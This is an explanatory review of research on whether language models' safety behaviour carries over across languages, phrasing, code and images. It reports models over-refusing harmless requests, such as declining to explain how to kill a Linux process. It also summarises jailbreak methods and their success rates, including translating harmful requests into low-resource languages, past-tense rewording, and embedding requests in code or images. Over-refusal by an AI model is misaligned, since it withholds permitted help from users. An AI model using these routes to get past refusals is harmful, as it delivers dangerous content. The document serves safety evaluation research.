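# How well the safety behaviour of language models transfers across languages, subjects and interaction formats

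## What does it mean for safety behaviour to transfer?

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time, following patterns learned from a large body of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with extra training. Some of that training teaches *safety behaviour*, which is what a model does to avoid causing harm, mainly declining harmful requests and not taking harmful actions. Developers teach this behaviour mostly through English text and short exchanges, but people also write to the models in Amharic or Yoruba, talk to them for hours, or let them run code and send email. Safety behaviour *transfers* to the extent that it persists when the setting changes in such ways.

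### How a model comes to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in existing documents, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to improve the predictions. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but has had little or no deliberate training in declining requests. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant.

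Post-training datasets are largely proprietary, according to *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), an analysis of refusals in such data. The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI are a useful exception, because their developers released the data for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. About three-quarters of them came from web pages, and a filter kept only pages containing English text.

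The usual first step of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, where the model practises on requests paired with good answers. To teach refusal, developers add harmful requests whose "good answer" is a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the quantity that training minimises as

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big], \qquad D = D_{\text{general}} \cup D_{\text{safe}}$$

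Here *x* is a request, *y* is the answer to imitate, and π is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to each token of that answer given the tokens before it. Lowering *L* makes the example answers more probable. The formula has no term for harm. A refusal is just another text to imitate, so the model learns *when* to refuse only from the examples in D_safe. According to the same paper's account of earlier experiments, a mix with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough for the model to answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely.

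Olmo 3's instruction-following version is close to that figure. Of its 2,152,112 supervised prompts, about 110,000 come from three safety collections, and another 100,000 or so come from Aya, a multilingual collection. The safety data and the multilingual data are separate, each about 5% of the total, so there are probably few examples of refusing requests written in Swahili.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually comes next. People compare two answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the assistant is trained to give answers that the second model rates highly. If the raters prefer a refusal over bomb-making instructions, refusing becomes more likely. Developers now often use a language model as the rater, or skip the second model and train on the preferred and rejected answers themselves (direct preference optimisation). Olmo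 3 was trained with direct preference optimisation on 259,922 prompts, about 27,000 of them from the safety collections and 6,523 from Aya, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

English dominates the safety data of the wider field too. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 78.5% of safety datasets were in English only. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual methods are expensive and depend on large annotated datasets and a steady supply of human feedback. Most languages have neither, and the shortage is worst for *low-resource languages*, which have little text in the training data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) adds that a well-trained model is likely to refuse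 when a developer asks it to translate harmful requests to build safety data in another language.

Developers have therefore relied on the hope that safety training in English carries over to other languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues called that assumption largely untested. Researchers have since tested it a good deal, and the industry no longer takes it for granted. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that safety training can become less effective outside English, particularly in lower-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages.

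### What can change

Researchers have studied changes of language most, but a request can also differ from the training examples in other ways. Its *form* can change when someone speaks it aloud, puts it in an image or writes it as code. Its *subject* can change too, and a model trained on many safety examples about weapons may have had few about financial fraud. *Conversation length* matters because a request at the fortieth turn has thirty-nine turns of context that a typical safety example lacks. A model may also gain *access to tools*, which it uses by issuing tool calls, structured instructions that make outside software do something. A model that pursues a task through such calls, often over many steps, is an *agent*. For an agent, safe behaviour includes not taking harmful actions, and learning this is different from learning to write a polite refusal. Olmo 3's supervised data has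 more than 200,000 examples of tool use, and the refusals that Ettinger and colleagues mention among them are for missing information or missing tools.

These changes can also occur together, as when someone speaks to an agent in Swahili for an hour. Most experiments vary one or two at a time.

### Matched requests

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests on an English test and 70% on a Korean one. The rates may differ only because the Korean test contains harder requests. To rule this out, researchers use *matched requests*, which present the same request in two settings so that only the setting differs. The *transfer gap* is the difference in safety behaviour between the two settings on matched requests.

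*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The model received the same 75 prompts in English and in machine translations into five other languages, and a *judge model* (a language model that grades other models' answers) labelled each response safe or unsafe. It labelled no English responses unsafe, but between five and eight in each of the other languages, 35 out of 375 in total. With so few prompts, the true English rate may not be zero, and the paper's uncertainty interval for the 50 plainest requests extends to 7.1%. But the unsafe rate was higher in all five other languages, and testing only in English would have missed this.

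Prompts with matching wording can still measure different things in different languages. The same experiment left out a set of prompts about copyrighted text because the model could reproduce English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba at all. Including these prompts would have made the Yoruba answers look safer because of the model's lack of ability rather than its restraint.

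With enough matched material, researchers can separate the effects of several factors. *RedVox* (2026) put the same items to several models in different languages, as text or speech, and used a regression to estimate how each factor changes the odds of an unsafe answer. All the non-English languages raised the odds, and so did speech, but the choice of model mattered most. The odds of a harmful response were 30 times higher for Voxtral than for GPT-realtime2. A transfer gap is therefore specific to a model and a pair of settings, and there is no single Swahili gap that applies to every model.

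Translating harmful requests out of English can make some models less safe and others safer. Neuwinger and colleagues translated HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and measured each model's *unsafe response rate*, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. (Many papers call this the attack success rate.) The rate rose from 0% in English to an average of 13.7% in translation for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, but fell from 13.0% to 5.3% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

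### A worked example

Averages like these don't show what happens to individual requests. Suppose a hypothetical model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests in English and 60 of the same 100 in Swahili. For simplicity, suppose also that it gives a harmful answer whenever it does not refuse.

| | Refused in Swahili | Answered in Swahili | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused in English** | 50 | 30 | 80 |
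| **Answered in English** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The transfer gap is 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points. However, of the 80 requests the model refused in English, it did not refuse 30 in Swahili. The gap is only 20 points because the model also refused ten requests in Swahili that it had answered in English, which offset ten of the lost refusals.

The *conditioned failure rate* leaves out those ten. It is the share of requests handled safely in the first setting that are handled unsafely in the second, which here is 30/80, or 37.5%.

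The right measure depends on who is using it. A company that wants to open its English service to Swahili speakers should look at the gap. If the new users send the same mix of harmful requests, 40 in every 100 will get a harmful answer, compared with 20 in English. A tester who has seen the model refuse a request in English, and wants to know whether it will also refuse in Swahili, needs the conditioned failure rate, which is more than a third. Someone with bad intentions who can try both languages can get harmful answers to 50 of the 100 requests, because the model refuses only the other 50 in both.

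Papers often report only the refusal rate in each language, which is not enough to determine the conditioned failure rate, the share of English refusals that are lost in the other language. If a model refuses 80 of 100 requests in English and 60 in Swahili, it could have lost as few as 20 refusals or as many as 40, so its conditioned failure rate could be anywhere from 25% to 50%. It loses 20 if every request it refuses in Swahili was also refused in English, and 40 if it refuses in Swahili all 20 requests that it did not refuse in English. The rate can be above zero even when the model refuses equally often in both languages. A model that refuses 80 requests in each could fail in Swahili on 20 of the 80 it refused in English, a rate of 25%, while refusing the 20 that it did not refuse in English.

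The conditioned failure rate also has a weakness, which is that it includes failures due to chance. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model can refuse an English question once and answer it the next time. In the extreme case where a model refuses every request with probability 0.8, independently each time, a second run in English would produce answers to 20% of the requests it had refused. A careful study therefore repeats the English run and attributes to Swahili only the failures above that baseline.

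### Why harmless requests belong in the test

A model that refused everything would have an unsafe response rate of zero in every language, but nobody would use it. *Over-refusal* is declining a harmless request. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a well-known example in which a user asks how to kill a Linux process (the ordinary term for stopping a program) and the model declines to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being".

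When a model gets better at refusing harmful requests, it can also start refusing more harmless ones. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (a system card is a safety report that accompanies a model) that, on cyber-related coding tests, the model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more harmless ones. By contrast, Anthropic found in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

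Tests of transfer should pair each harmful request with a harmless version in the same language. Neuwinger and colleagues made such versions by keeping the sentence and replacing the words that made it dangerous. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B each gave unsafe responses to 0.4% of translated HarmBench requests, but GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the harmless versions and Qwen3.5-27B refused only 3.5%. Qwen3.5-27B is therefore far better at telling the two kinds of request apart, which a test with only harmful requests could not have shown. The refusal rates probably overstate how often the models refuse harmless requests, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, but both models were tested on the same requests.

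The rates should also be kept separate because a model that barely understands a language may produce nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives an example from AfriqueQwen, a model adapted to African languages. The model complied with a dangerous question about self-harm in English, but when asked in Twi it copied the prompt and made up scripture, or its output became incoherent. This makes the model appear safer in Twi. To account for this problem, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports a comprehension rate, the share of prompts the model understood, and uses it to interpret any apparent advantage over English. High refusal rates call for the same caution, since a model may decline a harmless prompt because it doesn't understand it.

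Safety training can make a model's answers less helpful even when it doesn't refuse, and measures of over-refusal miss this loss. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four models with altered copies of themselves, made by removing the "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity on which refusal depends. Both versions answered harmless but sensitive-sounding questions in English and five other languages, and a judge model picked the more helpful answer. The paper used how often the altered copy won to measure the helpfulness lost to safety training in each language, which assumes that the copy is a fair stand-in for a model without safety training. The loss was generally larger in the other languages than in English, and in most cases speakers of those languages also got weaker protection from harmful answers. On two of the three question sets, differences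 in outright refusal explained little of the gap in helpfulness, because the models answered but gave less usable detail.

### Two expectations

If training on refusals gives a model a general concept of harm, the model should refuse a harmful request in any language it understands, in any form, and at any point in a conversation. Its transfer gaps should therefore be small. It should also answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as the one about the Linux process.

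Alternatively, the model may have learned surface patterns, such as certain English words or the way a dangerous question typically looks in a chat window. We would then expect it to comply with harmful requests that lack these patterns and refuse harmless ones that have them.

Each view has some support, but neither fully explains the evidence. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) locates parts of the network that contribute to safe answers in several languages, and strengthening them improved safety in languages absent from the fine-tuning. Neuwinger and colleagues found that the gains from their safety training were nearly as large in languages outside the training set. Purely English surface patterns could not produce these results. However, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) finds that refusal training in English alone does not make models safe in other languages,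 even for the same categories of harm, and that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. A fully general concept of harm should transfer equally well between related and unrelated languages, provided that the model understands them.

That proviso makes the dispute hard to settle from refusal rates alone. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, object that the standard unsafe response rate combines several causes of failure into one number. A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have misinterpreted the request, interpreted it correctly but failed to detect the harm, or detected the harm and answered anyway.

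## Do models refuse less reliably outside English?

Many models refuse fewer harmful requests in other languages than in English, and the gap is often largest in languages with little training text. But some models show the opposite pattern, and recent studies differ on how large and widespread the gap is.

### The first findings

The concern dates from 2023, when Yong, Menghini and Bach, in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated unsafe English requests into low-resource languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Translation raised the share that got past its safeguards from under 1% to 79%, according to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Lemofouet and colleagues put the figure for high-resource languages below 15%. Google's translation service already covered 77 low-resource languages and charged two US cents per 1,000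 characters, so the method took no expertise and almost no money. GPT-4 was also proficient enough in these languages to give harmful answers in them.

At about the same time, Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a benchmark (a standard test set) of 315 harmful requests, each in English and nine other languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recounts their finding that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when the user was not trying to get around the safeguards. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result with a larger benchmark, XSafety. All four models tested were much less safe in other languages than in English, and did worst in Bengali, Hindi and Japanese.

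Most safety researchers nevertheless continued to study models in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the imbalance was growing and that even widely used languages other than English received little attention.

Translation alone now seems to be a much weaker attack on commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, sent seven of them single MultiJail requests in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the requests in any language, reaching 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model gave harmful answers least often in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant. Language mainly affected how often the models produced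 irrelevant or nonsensical text. However, Marx and Dunaiski kept only the 47 requests with the best machine translations, too few to detect a modest gap.

### Ten models in 79 languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) found much higher rates in a much broader study, which tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Its conditioned failure rates, which cover only the requests that a model handled safely in English, averaged between 21.9% and 44.4%, depending on the model.

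*The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), by Welo Data, a company that has publicised Migone's research, gives more detail about what appears to be the same experiment. The requests came from existing collections, including MultiJail and HarmBench, and commercial software translated them into the 78 languages. The ten models produced more than 210,000 answers, roughly 270 per model in each language, and an automated grader marked each one safe or unsafe. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60–90% higher in Niger-Congo languages (the family that includes Yoruba and Swahili) and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. Word order made no meaningful difference. Welo Data attributes the pattern to how much text from each family the models learned from, but it sells multilingual evaluations and so has a commercial interest in showing that English tests are not enough.

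Migone is more cautious about the language families. The ten models broadly agree on which families are hardest, but translations into these families also tend to be poor. A model may therefore fail on a Nilo-Saharan language because the request was badly translated. The models also differ in how hard they find each family, and those differences remained after every control Migone applied. Bad translation is unlikely to explain them, because all ten models received the same translations.

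The study gives little support for ranking the models. Migone estimated the conditioned failure rate in three ways from the same answers, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method.

### Separating the causes of an unsafe answer

Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to separate the causes that a single failure rate combines. A low exam score can mean a weak pupil or a hard exam, and the method estimates the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty from which pupils answered which questions correctly. Here the language models are the pupils, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct.

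Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail to test 16 models from five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. These were mostly the smaller, cheaper versions that companies released in 2024 and 2025. They ran most models under four settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, which made 61 "configurations" in all. With ten answers to every request in every language, they collected about 1.9 million responses. Their formula for the probability that model *j* responds safely to request *i* in language *L* is

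$$P(\text{safe}_{ijL}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

The function σ converts the difference between robustness and difficulty into a probability. The probability is 50% when the two are equal and rises as robustness increases relative to difficulty.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ (model robustness) | How reliably the model gives safe answers, with English as the reference |
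| δ (model–language adjustment) | How much more or less robust this model is in this language |
| β (prompt hardness) | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ (language difficulty) | The difficulty that the language adds to every request |
| τ (prompt-specific gap) | The extra difficulty of this request in this language, after accounting for the other terms |
| α (discrimination) | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

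Suppose a model has robustness 2 and receives a request of hardness 1, with α set to 1. The difference is 1, so the model responds safely 73% of the time in English, where δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition. If Swahili adds a general difficulty of 0.5, the difference falls to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. If this request also has a gap of 1.5 in Swahili, the difference becomes −1 and the probability falls to 27%. An ordinary safety score would reflect the fall from 73% to 27% without showing that most of it came from the gap specific to this request.

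The data alone cannot fully separate γ from τ, because raising the difficulty of Swahili by one and lowering every Swahili request's own gap by one would give identical predictions. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by choosing 40 "anchor" requests whose difficulty seemed to vary least between languages and holding their gaps close to zero. For the remaining requests, they assumed that most gaps are small unless the answers give strong evidence otherwise. Anchors are hard to choose correctly. In a simulation where half of the requests had gaps like those in the real data, 27% of the chosen anchors differed between languages.

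When Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula without one language, it still predicted well in that language, ranking a safe answer above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time. Simpler predictors based on past rates in each language did no better than chance. The formula did less well when they left out a whole model family. In that test, looking up how other models had done on the same request in the same language gave slightly better predictions.

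Sizeable request-specific gaps were most common in Javanese (44% of requests outside the anchor set) and Swahili (34%). In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27%. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these gaps, although a few bad translations had large effects. One request, about hot-wiring a car, accounted for seven of the 15 largest gaps. Its Bengali translation asked about *warming* a car, so a model that answered it may just have been answering a harmless question.

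Some of MultiJail's English requests are also faulty. One asks how to *prevent* criminals from using the writer's credit card details online. A judge model rated 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or open to a harmless reading. Refusing these requests makes a model look safer than it is.

### Models that fail more often in English

The most surprising result, which does not depend on the formula, is that in 22 of the 61 configurations the model gave unsafe answers more often in English than in any of the other nine languages. These 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude ones. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so it is fairer to count models, and the reversal appeared in six of 16. GPT models more often followed the 2023 pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The reversal means little in practice for DeepSeek,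 whose overall unsafe response rate was only about 3%, but it was large for Grok.

Grok seems safer in Bengali or Javanese, possibly because it doesn't understand the question. To check this, Zhang and colleagues used another language model to find answers that showed Grok hadn't understood the language, then recalculated the rates without them.

| Grok's unsafe response rate | English | Javanese | Swahili | Bengali |
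|---|---|---|---|---|
| All valid answers | 22.0% | 15.4% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Without failures to understand | 22.3% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 12.5% |

The correction hardly changes the rates, but the check could only catch obvious failures, such as an irrelevant reply or a request for a translation. It counted any refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so it would miss cases where a model half understood a Javanese question and refused as a precaution.

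Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety and again found the reversal, in 22 of 53 configurations. This count matches the first partly by coincidence, because eight Grok configurations no longer showed the reversal and eight GPT configurations now did. The reversal is therefore not limited to MultiJail, but whether a model shows it can depend on the set of requests.

Open models are divided in the same way. Neuwinger and colleagues measured unsafe response rates on translations of the WildGuard test, another set of harmful requests. The table gives their results for four models in seven languages.

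| Language | Llama-3.3-70B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Apertus-70B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.9% | 4.1% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Chinese | 12.2% | 7.5% | 15.5% | 0.4% |
| Arabic | 10.9% | 11.5% | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| Czech | 1.7% | 11.3% | 16.3% | 0.3% |
| Bulgarian | 6.0% | 11.4% | 20.6% | 0.5% |
| Bengali | 6.8% | 15.6% | 10.8% | 0.4% |
| Amharic | 5.0% | 3.9% | 9.0% | 0.9% |

Llama is about seven times as likely to give an unsafe answer in English as in Czech, while Olmo and Apertus are far less safe in Czech than in English. GPT-OSS stays below 1% in every language. Unsafe answers don't consistently become more common as training text becomes scarcer. Olmo has its lowest rate in Amharic, which has much less text online than Czech or Chinese. Poor understanding may again explain this, and the Amharic figures are the least reliable in the table. Apertus gets stuck repeating itself on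 most Amharic requests, so its 9.0% rate is based only on the rest, which aren't representative.

Nobody has yet explained the reversal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently, which would fit with the reversal being concentrated in certain model families. They also consider whether requests first written in English work better in English, but think this is unlikely.

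### Can both studies be right?

Migone found substantial failures in low-resource languages for all ten models, while Zhang and colleagues found that some models are safer in such languages than in English. They disagree partly because they measured different things. Migone's conditioned failure rate leaves out requests that become safe in translation, so it can never show that a model is safer in another language. Grok's non-reasoning versions, which answer without working through the problem first, gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of requests in English and 18.8% in Bengali. A model with these rates is safer in Bengali, but if all its Bengali failures were on the 64.6% of requests it had handled safely in English, its conditioned failure rate would be 18.8/64.6, or 29%, well inside Migone's range.

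Welo Data's figures suggest the same, if they describe the same answers. No model's unsafe response rate rose by more than 25 percentage points, yet the highest conditioned failure rate was 44.4%. Some requests must therefore have received safer answers in translation, unless that model had already answered more than two-fifths of the English requests unsafely.

Chance also raises the conditioned rate. Zhang and colleagues collected ten answers to each request to average out this noise, and found that answers were less consistent in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

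Even so, the choice of measure cannot explain the whole difference. If a model is safe on 80% of English requests and fails on 21.9% of those same requests in translation, it gives unsafe answers to at least 17.5% of all the translated requests. Outside the Grok family, no configuration that Zhang and colleagues tested averaged more than 11.8% unsafe answers across the ten languages.

The choice of languages probably explains some of the remainder. MultiJail's three low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, each with tens of millions of speakers. Migone's 78 languages include many with much less text online. Only one of Zhang and colleagues' ten languages, Swahili, belongs to either of the two families where Welo Data found the highest odds of an unsafe answer.

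Translation is the other likely source. Migone appears to disagree with Zhang and colleagues about how much it matters, probably because the range of translation quality in their studies was very different. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found notable problems in only 11% of the MultiJail translations they rated. When nearly all the translations are good, their quality cannot explain much of the variation in safety. Migone used machine translation into 78 languages, where the quality probably varied far more.

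Bad translation can raise or lower the measured rate of harmful answers. It can remove the harmful meaning, so that the model answers a harmless question and a grader working from the English original marks the answer unsafe. It can also turn the request into nonsense, so that the model replies with nonsense and looks safe. Marx and Dunaiski blame poor translation for the relatively low rates of harmful answers they saw in longer conversations in Xhosa and Zulu. When native speakers corrected the wording and carried on the conversations themselves, the rates rose by 12 to 13 points. But human testers also raised the rate by 15 points in English, where there was nothing to translate, so much of the increase in Xhosa and Zulu probably came from the testers' skill in adapting to the model's replies.

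Safety probably weakens in many low-resource languages, but translation errors and chance probably make Migone's rates overstate how much. Some model families are probably exceptions, at least in the larger languages. A direct test would run the same models on the same requests several times and publish how many outcomes changed in each direction. The graders would also need checking. According to the Frontier Model Forum, joint tests by several governments found that automated judges differed materially from human experts in several languages.

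### European languages

Safety can also weaken in languages that are much closer to English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* introduced RefusEU, a dataset with 1,400 harmful test requests in each of 12 European languages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the requests in English and 0.7% in German, but to 13.0% in Czech, 33.7% in Slovenian and 34.6% in Latvian. The rate was only 2.3% in Polish, which the paper groups with the low-resource languages.

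The larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a higher rate of unsafe responses in English (3.3%) than in German, French, Spanish, Italian or Portuguese, but a lower rate than in Latvian (5.6%) or Slovenian (7.4%). A tester who tried only the major Western European languages would conclude that this model is least safe in English.

Language models wrote RefusEU's requests separately in each language, following the same list of crimes and writing styles, instead of translating them. The Latvian requests may therefore be harder than the English ones. That cannot be the whole explanation, because both Llama models received the same requests and the gap between Latvian and English shrank from 34 points in the smaller model to 2.4 in the larger.

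Tests that put the same requests to the smaller Llama in different languages confirm that it refuses less reliably outside English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) used translations of XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe requests in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish, and the drop was statistically significant in nine of 11 languages. A second model refused unsafe requests at about the same rate in every language, but it also refused 6.4% of the safe requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

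Safety behaviour can also be weaker in Italian, which has far more text online than Latvian. *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (Wu and Brandao, 2026) compared English and Italian in small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. Most did worse in Italian, and extra safety training had inconsistent effects.

### Translated requests and local ones

Most of these experiments translate requests first written in English, which keeps the comparison fair but carries over the assumptions of the original. One MultiJail request asks for an American senator's Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to examine 30 perfectly translated requests that showed unusually large gaps between languages. The speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some requests referred to something foreign to speakers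 of the language, and in five the wording seemed less threatening, less specific, or more or less formal than in English. Because there were so few cases, Zhang and colleagues consider culture a plausible but unconfirmed contributor to the largest gaps.

Translated prompts also leave out harms that English-speaking writers would not think of. Red-teamers (people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave) working in eight languages have distinguished "global" harms, which matter everywhere, from "local" ones, which depend on a place's history or prejudices. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* reports that in Nigerian Pidgin, requests involving cultural stereotypes got past the safeguards more often than any other kind.

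Researchers can make requests more realistic by *localising* them (adapting the names, institutions and situations to the new culture) or by having native speakers write new requests. *LinguaSafe* (2025) combines translated, localised and native material in 12 languages. However, localised and native requests are not equivalent across languages. If a model answers a native Hausa request and refuses an English one, the cause may be the language, the situation or the wording.

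*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with harmful requests written directly in four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of the English versions, but only 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. However, the English requests were blunt questions, while the others presented the same aim as folklore, history or role-play, which can make a model more compliant in English too. The scoring looked for English phrases such as "I can't", so a polite refusal in Yoruba could count as a harmful answer. With only 14 requests per language, a single response changes the refusal rate by about seven percentage points. The results are good reason to study these languages further, but they don't measure the gap with English.

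A better design includes a literal translation and a localised version of each request in the same language, so researchers can compare the two. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* does this for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, mainly to study what happens inside the models.

In July 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published a comparison of how current commercial chatbots respond to antisemitism in English and Persian. All of them were worse at identifying and rejecting it in Persian, according to *ADL: World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* in The Jerusalem Post. The test covered 800 responses from four platforms, according to a Russian-language news report by Kener (2026), *Чат-боты с ИИ не могут выявить антисемитизм на фарси*. The platforms were ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude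 and Grok, and the material included stereotypes and conspiracy theories, according to another by Rudich (2026), *ИИ-платформы не справляются с пропагандой ненависти на фарси*.

If the responses were evenly divided, each platform gave 100 in each language, enough to reveal a large gap but not to rank the platforms precisely. Grok was among those that did worse in Persian, although Zhang and colleagues had found it less safe in English than in any other language they tested. The two results are compatible because doing well on the Persian test took more than refusal. A chatbot had to recognise a false claim about Jews as Persian speakers would phrase it and explain why it was wrong. A model that is just as willing to refuse in Persian can still fail at this because it knows less about the subject in that language.

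## Does refusal survive when a request arrives as code, an image or speech?

Even in English, a harmful request can look nothing like the examples in a model's safety training if someone rewords it, asks for the answer as a program, puts the words in a picture or says them aloud. Recent models handle some of these changes almost perfectly, but other changes produce gaps in refusal as large as those between languages.

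### Same meaning, same treatment

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard called structural safety generalisation. Requests that mean the same thing should get equally safe responses whatever their structure, including language, medium and how the text is divided. The idea narrows an older one, mismatched generalisation, in which safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do.

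The formal version uses a pairing, *M*, that links each request in one set to a request in another set with the same meaning and harmfulness. One set might contain typed requests and the other images of the same text. A model is "M-link safe" if, whenever it responds safely to one request in a pair, it also responds safely to the other, which means the conditioned failure rate must be zero in both directions. The hypothetical model that refused 30 requests only in English and ten only in Swahili would fail on 40 of its 100 pairs.

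This standard requires consistency but sets no minimum level of safety. A model that answers every harmful request passes, because it never gives a safe response that could fail to carry over. Answers also vary by chance, which makes a literal guarantee impossible, so researchers compare rates instead. The standard is appealing because anyone with matched requests can test it. Broomfield and colleagues also suggest starting with the weaker goal of removing failures that people can explain and that recur across models and harmful aims.

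### Wording and code

The best-known early failure came from changing only the tense of a request. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, gave harmful answers to 1% of direct requests from a standard set, but to 88% when each request could be reworded in the past tense up to 20 times. Part of the difference may come from the extra attempts. Changing the tense also changes the request slightly, since a question about the past could come from someone interested in history. Future-tense versions worked less well, which suggests that the models treated historical questions as more innocent than hypothetical ones.

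Developers can close a gap like this once they know about it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that adding past-tense examples to the training data made it feasible to defend GPT-3.5 Turbo. But such training may not protect against much else. In *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, Long, Peng and colleagues (2026) systematically altered the surface form of requests while keeping the meaning recoverable. Models trained to resist one kind of alteration still failed on slight variations of it.

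*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested the effect of wording more cleanly, using harmless requests that sound risky. It kept the requests that a model refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that has no harmful associations. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing an unimportant word instead changed the rate by at most two points, so editing alone did not cause the drop. This shows that the models decide partly by vocabulary, as the surface-pattern view predicts. However, the researchers chose the words partly by measuring the models' internal activity, and replacing a random word with a synonym would presumably matter less. The experiment also doesn't measure how often models comply with harmful requests.

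Asking for a program can have a larger effect. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of test sets for malicious code, includes results from its authors' unpublished benchmark of 13 programming models. These models refused nearly all requests for information about a harmful topic, but their refusal rates were 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points lower for matched requests for working code. The two requests are not equivalent, because a working program gives the user more than an explanation does. The program is also usually more dangerous, which makes the lower refusal rates harder to excuse.

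Merely placing a request among code seems to matter less. In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026), coding assistants that refused harmful requests in chat mostly still refused when the same request was placed in a data file or written as a single code edit, but they failed to refuse when it was spread through a longer programming task.

### Text inside images

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, and most can read words in a picture. Broomfield and colleagues tested such models on the same 500 harmful instructions presented as typed text, as text in one image and as text spread over several images. They counted a response as unsafe if the grader found any engagement with the harmful aim, which is a low threshold.

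| Unsafe response rate (models of 2024) | Typed | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
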